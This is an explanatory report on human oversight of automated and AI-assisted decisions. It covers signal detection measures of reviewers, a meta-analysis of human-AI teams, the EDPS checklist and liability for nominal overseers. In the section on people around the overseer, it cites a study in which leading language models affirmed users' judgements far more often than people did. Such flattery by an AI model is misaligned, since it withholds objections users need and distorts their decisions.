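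### Green's critique and the replies

Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's directive on automated decision-making does. The other seven require "meaningful" human input, which the UK has since made part of its legal test for automated decisions.

Restricting solely automated decisions encourages organisations to add token human reviewers, as it does in data protection law. Giving officials discretion to override recommendations helps only if they use it well, because overriding a correct recommendation does harm. Requiring meaningful human input comes closest to describing useful oversight, but it still rests on the assumption that people can provide such input.

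Green argues that people mostly can't oversee algorithms effectively. They follow wrong outputs, and when they do override a system, its output is often correct. He found no reliable remedy in explanations, training or having people judge a case before seeing the system's output. He also argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false security and helps agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. For example, an agency accused of using a biased benefits algorithm can reply that a caseworker made every decision.

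Green would replace this with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision and support any human oversight it proposes with empirical evidence. The public must then be able to review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency can't adopt the algorithm without approval. Under such a rule, the Polish government could have tested its profiling system by giving clerks some deliberately wrong profiles while they handled their normal caseload. If the clerks had corrected few of the errors, the government would have had to improve the arrangement or abandon the system before profiling anyone.

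Sterz and colleagues read the research more favourably. They cite cases in which operators identified a system's errors, and progress in understanding what helps them do so. One promising method is conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers that has a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. A person chooses among the answers if there are several, and the decision goes through automatically if there is only one. For certain tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set, but this restriction also stops them from correcting the system when the set omits the right answer.

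Green's alternative also faces practical objections. A small town council may not be able to afford an experiment, and a test before adoption can't show how attentive staff will be five years later. Private companies have no obvious equivalent of democratic approval. National bodies could share test results, and organisations could repeat the tests, but both would cost money.

These objections concern how much testing is feasible. They don't justify the still common practice of offering human review as a safeguard without any evidence that it works. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes a human in the loop as the safeguard American policymakers are adopting by default for AI in government.

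### Measuring an overseer

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise, can be used to test an overseer. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair outputs. The signal is a wrong output. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs the overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the overseer rejects.

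The two rates combine into a measure of how well the overseer tells wrong outputs from right ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. Someone who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of correct ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone who rejects wrong and correct outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, no matter how often they override the system.

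Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also overturns 3% of the correct ones. For simplicity, assume that overturning a wrong output corrects it and overturning a correct one makes it wrong.

| | Reviewer overturns it | Reviewer lets it stand |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong outputs | 120 errors corrected | 80 errors missed |
| 9,800 correct outputs | 294 errors introduced | 9,506 remain correct |

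The reviewer has a d′ of about 2.1, which is far better than guessing. Yet review raises the number of errors from 200 to 374, because correct outputs are so common that wrongly overturning even 3% of them adds more errors than the reviewer fixes. The reviewer fixes 120 errors, so review reduces the total only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 120 correct outputs, or about 1.2% of them.

The same reviewer could do better by overriding less often. Someone's ability to tell right from wrong outputs can stay the same while they demand more or less evidence before they object. With d′ fixed at 2.1, the standard model gives these results:

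| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | Wrong outputs caught | Total errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | About 1,020 |
| 3% | 60% | 374 |
| 0.5% | 33% | About 183 |

The most cautious of these reviewers misses two-thirds of the errors but is the only one who reduces the total number. Comparing totals treats every error as equally harmful, which is often wrong. At a 3% false-alarm rate, review is still worthwhile if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as one the reviewer introduces. A missed tumour would easily meet that condition if a false alarm led only to another scan.

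An override rate cannot show any of this. The reviewer in the first table overturned 414 outputs, or 4.1%. Someone who overturned 414 outputs at random would have the same rate, but would correct about eight errors, introduce about 406 new ones and leave nearly 600 uncorrected.

An organisation can estimate false alarms by asking experts to re-examine the overrides. In this example, the experts would find that 71% of the overrides were mistaken. The organisation can measure the hit rate by planting known errors. If the reviewer catches 30 of 50, the estimated hit rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from someone who approves almost everything, but not to rank two careful reviewers.

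All these calculations require knowing which outputs are wrong, which is difficult when judging whether a decision was fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a system that considers ten women and ten men and invites three women and four men to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness under the provider's chosen measure. But inviting one more woman would remove the gap, and a recruiter who has read the applications may think the result fair. It is unclear whether the provider's measure binds her. If experts can't agree on the right answer, they can't count the recruiter's hits and false alarms.

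### Adding a second checker

An organisation could have two people check the outputs and overturn any that either of them objects to. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches works similarly, because both people must confirm the match.

The first reviewer missed 80 errors. If the second also catches 60% of errors, independently of the first, 32 of the 80 remain. But errors that one person misses are often hard for anyone to see. If the second reviewer misses 80% of what the first missed, 64 remain, and the organisation has paid for another full check that caught 16 more errors.

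Two checkers are likely to miss the same errors if they have the same training, use the same screen and read the same persuasive explanation. The second is even more likely to miss an error if they know a colleague has already approved the output. Hiding the first verdict is an easy improvement, but giving the second checker different information, such as the original documents, would probably help more.

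Those figures count only missed errors. If the second checker also wrongly overturns 3% of the correct outputs that the first let through, introduced errors rise from 294 to about 579. The organisation could instead require both people to object before an output is changed. With independent checkers, that would correct 72 errors and introduce about nine, leaving about 137 errors in total. Real colleagues make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Requiring two objections makes more sense when missed errors and false alarms do similar harm, and acting on one makes sense when a missed error is much worse.

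### When people and AI decide together

The largest body of evidence concerns people who use an AI's advice to make a decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well humans did alone, AI did alone, and the two did together.

The results use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations so that researchers can compare experiments with different scoring systems. A positive figure means the combination did better.

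| Human and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Whichever was better alone, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice usually improved people's performance, but on average people and AI together did worse than whichever of them would have done better alone. Humans made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

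For example, one of the experiments included two tasks on which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

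These results suggest that giving a human the final say may reduce accuracy more, relative to the AI alone, once the AI becomes better than the human at the task. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Humanwashing* that improved models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes, but this doesn't follow from a loss measured against the AI alone. Compared with people alone, the gains tended to be larger when the AI was the better performer (g = 0.74).

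The paper's main criticism is of "humanwashing", which it defines as using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look good without explaining what the human does or achieves. For example, a company could mislead people by reporting only that its AI helps staff perform better, because staff may still be making the AI's decisions worse.

The experiments in the meta-analysis varied widely, mostly took place outside real workplaces, and all predate current AI systems. They measured performance, so they can't show whether someone deserves a human decision for other reasons. Newer medical studies also give mixed results. Clinicians working with AI did better on knee scans than either did alone, but physicians using a chatbot scored far below the chatbot by itself.

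In most of the experiments, the human and the AI both made the whole decision. Only three experiments tested a fixed division of work between the human and the AI, and their combined result was positive but uncertain (g = 0.22, confidence interval −0.42 to 0.87). The result for tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, was also positive but uncertain. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on both, which is sensible because the usual decision aids achieved so little.

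### The evidence for each remedy

Explanations were one of those aids, and on average they did not significantly change how well people and the AI performed together. Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the AI gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. An explanation can describe how a system normally reaches its recommendations without showing that the system can't handle the current case.

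Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis either. A newer trial found a benefit from a traffic-light display based on ratings by other AI models, though it tested errors that researchers had planted. Confidence scores may be more useful for deciding which cases a person sees. If 120 of the 200 errors in the earlier example were among the 1,000 outputs with the lowest confidence, the same reviewer, checking only those 1,000, would correct 72 errors and introduce about 26. The total would fall from 200 to about 154, whereas checking all 10,000 raised it to 374. In the same total time, the reviewer could also spend ten times as long on each case.

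Sending a reviewer just the low-confidence outputs works only if low confidence indicates errors, and the organisation would still need to check a random sample of the outputs the reviewer doesn't see.

People form more independent opinions when they are asked to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. However, the trial with American physicians did not settle whether judging first protects patients better when the AI is wrong.

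Judging every case before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes almost as long as doing the work without AI. A lender with 10,000 applications could instead require loan officers to do this for 500 chosen at random, and record how often they abandon a correct decision after seeing the software's recommendation.

Training alone looks like a weaker remedy. The physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse with flawed advice than with good advice, and despite the JRC's warning, professionals followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one. According to Sterz and colleagues, earlier studies of training found inconsistent benefits.

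A course also can't replace continued practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. She may lose the ability to notice a strategic omission, which is what her employer needs her to find. This is an illustration rather than a finding, and the colonoscopy studies disagree on whether doctors lose skill. Her employer could reduce the risk by having her draft some contracts without AI.

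Planted errors are a good way to measure reviewers' attention. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands revealed lapses that no record of ordinary approvals could have shown. The experiment didn't test whether planting errors regularly also keeps people attentive. The errors would have to resemble real ones, or reviewers would learn to spot the tests. An employer would also need a reliable way to remove the errors before they affected anyone, and should tell reviewers afterwards what they missed.

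Some evidence supports limiting workloads. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many requests, and a 2017 study that the EDPS cites found that time pressure can worsen automation bias. Green gave overseers' tight schedules as a reason why oversight fails, according to the Ford School (2025), where he teaches. None of this establishes how many cases a person can safely review in a day, which must depend on the task. A limit on cases could also achieve little if managers filled the freed time with other work.

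In the workshops on checking an AI's grading, Faas and colleagues found that participants would rather learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and concentrate on borderline answers than check every test. A reviewer who knows where a system tends to fail could plausibly catch more errors in the same time, though the workshops did not measure this.

The authority to stop a system protects against errors with a common cause. Suppose that 150 of the 200 errors arise because the software misreads one type of form. A reviewer who notices the pattern after 30 errors and stops the software from processing that form can prevent the other 120. A reviewer who may only correct individual cases would have to catch each of those 120 separately. The evidence for protecting this authority comes mainly from failures, such as the case of the Polish clerks who feared repercussions if they overrode a profile.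 These cases show that fear can keep people from using authority they formally have, but not how many errors a protected right to stop the system would prevent.

### The EDPS assumptions and checklist

The EDPS's 2025 report identifies a dozen mistaken assumptions about the technology, the people who oversee it and how the two interact. One is that a system will hand difficult cases to a human. It can fail to do so when it doesn't detect that a case is difficult. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health, whose symptom checker in Britain's health service failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks.

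It is also wrong to assume that people and machines will naturally combine their strengths. Boeing expected its MCAS flight software to adjust the 737 MAX's stabiliser while pilots dealt with less predictable situations. Two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the software unexpectedly pushed the nose down and the pilots, who had too little information and training, struggled to override it.

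The EDPS also warns against using oversight to compensate for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, and its providers relied on doctors to notice. Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

In May 2026 the EDPS published a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes most of the remedies discussed above:

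- a maximum workload for each shift, and no other tasks during oversight;
- authority to stop the whole system without fear of reprisal;
- an independent check by a second person when a decision has legal effects or a high impact;
- planted anomalies, with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond;
- training that uses known failures, and regular tests of how staff decide without the system;
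- confidence scores, and a plain-language summary of the system's logic or reasoning.

The checklist cites no tests of these measures. Judged by the evidence above, its best advice is to measure results. It suggests tracking the share of errors that reviewers catch as well as how often they override the system, and auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%, that includes both positive and negative outcomes. An audit of refusals alone would miss every wrongly approved application. In the example with 10,000 outputs, a 10% sample would contain about eight of the 80 errors that the reviewer missed and 29 of the 294 that the reviewer introduced.

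The items on confidence scores and explanations have weaker support as ways to improve oversight. The EDPS itself warned in an earlier report that an explanation can create false confidence. Explanations may still be worth providing, because people affected by a decision need to understand it to contest it.

Some items could also work badly in practice. The checklist gives no figure for the maximum workload, so an institution could satisfy that item with a quota of 600 cases a day. It recommends recording how often overseers agree with each other, but two people who miss the same errors will often agree. It also suggests a formal procedure, which may involve senior management, for when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. This could prevent harmful overrides, but a junior employee may accept a wrong output rather than argue about it with senior managers.

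The EDPS says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production. The signal detection example shows why an institution might be tempted to ignore this. If 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong instead of 200, the same reviewer would reduce the errors to 1,040. Oversight would look like a great success, but the people affected would face nearly three times as many errors as with the better system and the same reviewer.

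In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that a checklist is simple to use but may not reveal whether oversight works, while testing people in each setting takes considerable resources. The EDPS doesn't present its list as a formal test of compliance. An institution with little money could first use the list to find obvious gaps, such as an overseer with no power to override the system, and then spend what it has on a small test with planted errors.

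### The people around the overseer

*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on overseers' relationships with each other, with the developers and with the people their decisions affect. For example, a recruiter may learn from a colleague that the software undervalues applicants who have taken career breaks, but a developer can correct the fault only if someone reports it.

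AI could weaken these relationships. Banks suggests that a precise score or a convincing text may make professionals less likely to ask a colleague for advice. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred those models. Someone who consults such a model may therefore not hear an objection they need. Banks bases her theory on research into how expertise develops in organisations, but she doesn't test whether better relationships help overseers catch more errors.

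Her proposal also partly conflicts with using independent checkers, since colleagues who discuss every case may adopt each other's mistakes. An organisation can get much of the benefit of both by having colleagues record separate decisions before they discuss their differences. Gaube and colleagues similarly recommend dividing oversight among several people, for example by having a specialist review borderline cases.

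### Liability and material control

Better oversight arrangements cost money, and an organisation has less reason to pay for them if a court will blame the overseer instead. An article in JOLT Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, calls such an overseer a "liability sponge" and proposes changing the standard of oversight in negligence law.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that the law should assign responsibility according to how an oversight arrangement works, because many failures are outside the human's control. The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta makes a similar argument about civil liability in Spain and France. The abstract of her article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), argues that a person may sign a decision at a point where nobody controls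 it.

She proposes four conditions for material control: the person must have access to the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real chance to contradict it and have effective power to intervene. Sterz and colleagues proposed similar conditions for effective oversight, but theirs also include the overseer's intentions. A court would also ask whether the person used the control they had.

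Suppose a loan officer has 20 seconds for each application and can't see the income figures behind the score. The software has misread an applicant's salary, and the officer confirms the refusal. On Silva Urdaneta's account, the officer probably lacked material control. That wouldn't automatically make the bank or the software company liable. A court would have to identify who controlled the conditions that mattered. The bank might have controlled the time limit, and the software company might have controlled whether the officer could see the figures.

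The applicant would still have to prove that poor oversight caused her loss, which is difficult because even a good reviewer might have missed the error. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the doctrine of loss of chance, which compensates someone for losing the opportunity of a better outcome. If proper review would have caught the error 60% of the time and the refusal cost the applicant €10,000, a court applying the doctrine might award her €6,000. Tests with planted errors could help establish that percentage.

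In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) starts from the company's duties and asks which precautions were possible and which were reasonable. Evidence about remedies matters to both questions. It would be hard to call a bank careless for leaving out explanations that rarely help, but easier if it never checked whether its officers could catch an error in 20 seconds.

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider points out that people also exercise control long before an overseer sees an output, through their choices about data, design, training and testing. Tschider also argues that people harmed by unsafe AI products have very few legal options. The EU considered a directive on AI liability but withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues note that the proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to claim that a human was involved.

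Tying fault to material control removes some of that incentive, because a nominal reviewer would no longer protect the company. An overseer with material control could still be at fault, such as a loan officer who has an hour for each file, access to the income figures and full authority to approve the loan, but confirms the refusal without reading the file. A court would need records to tell that officer from a nominal reviewer, so Silva Urdaneta treats traceability as a matter of evidence, separate from control itself.
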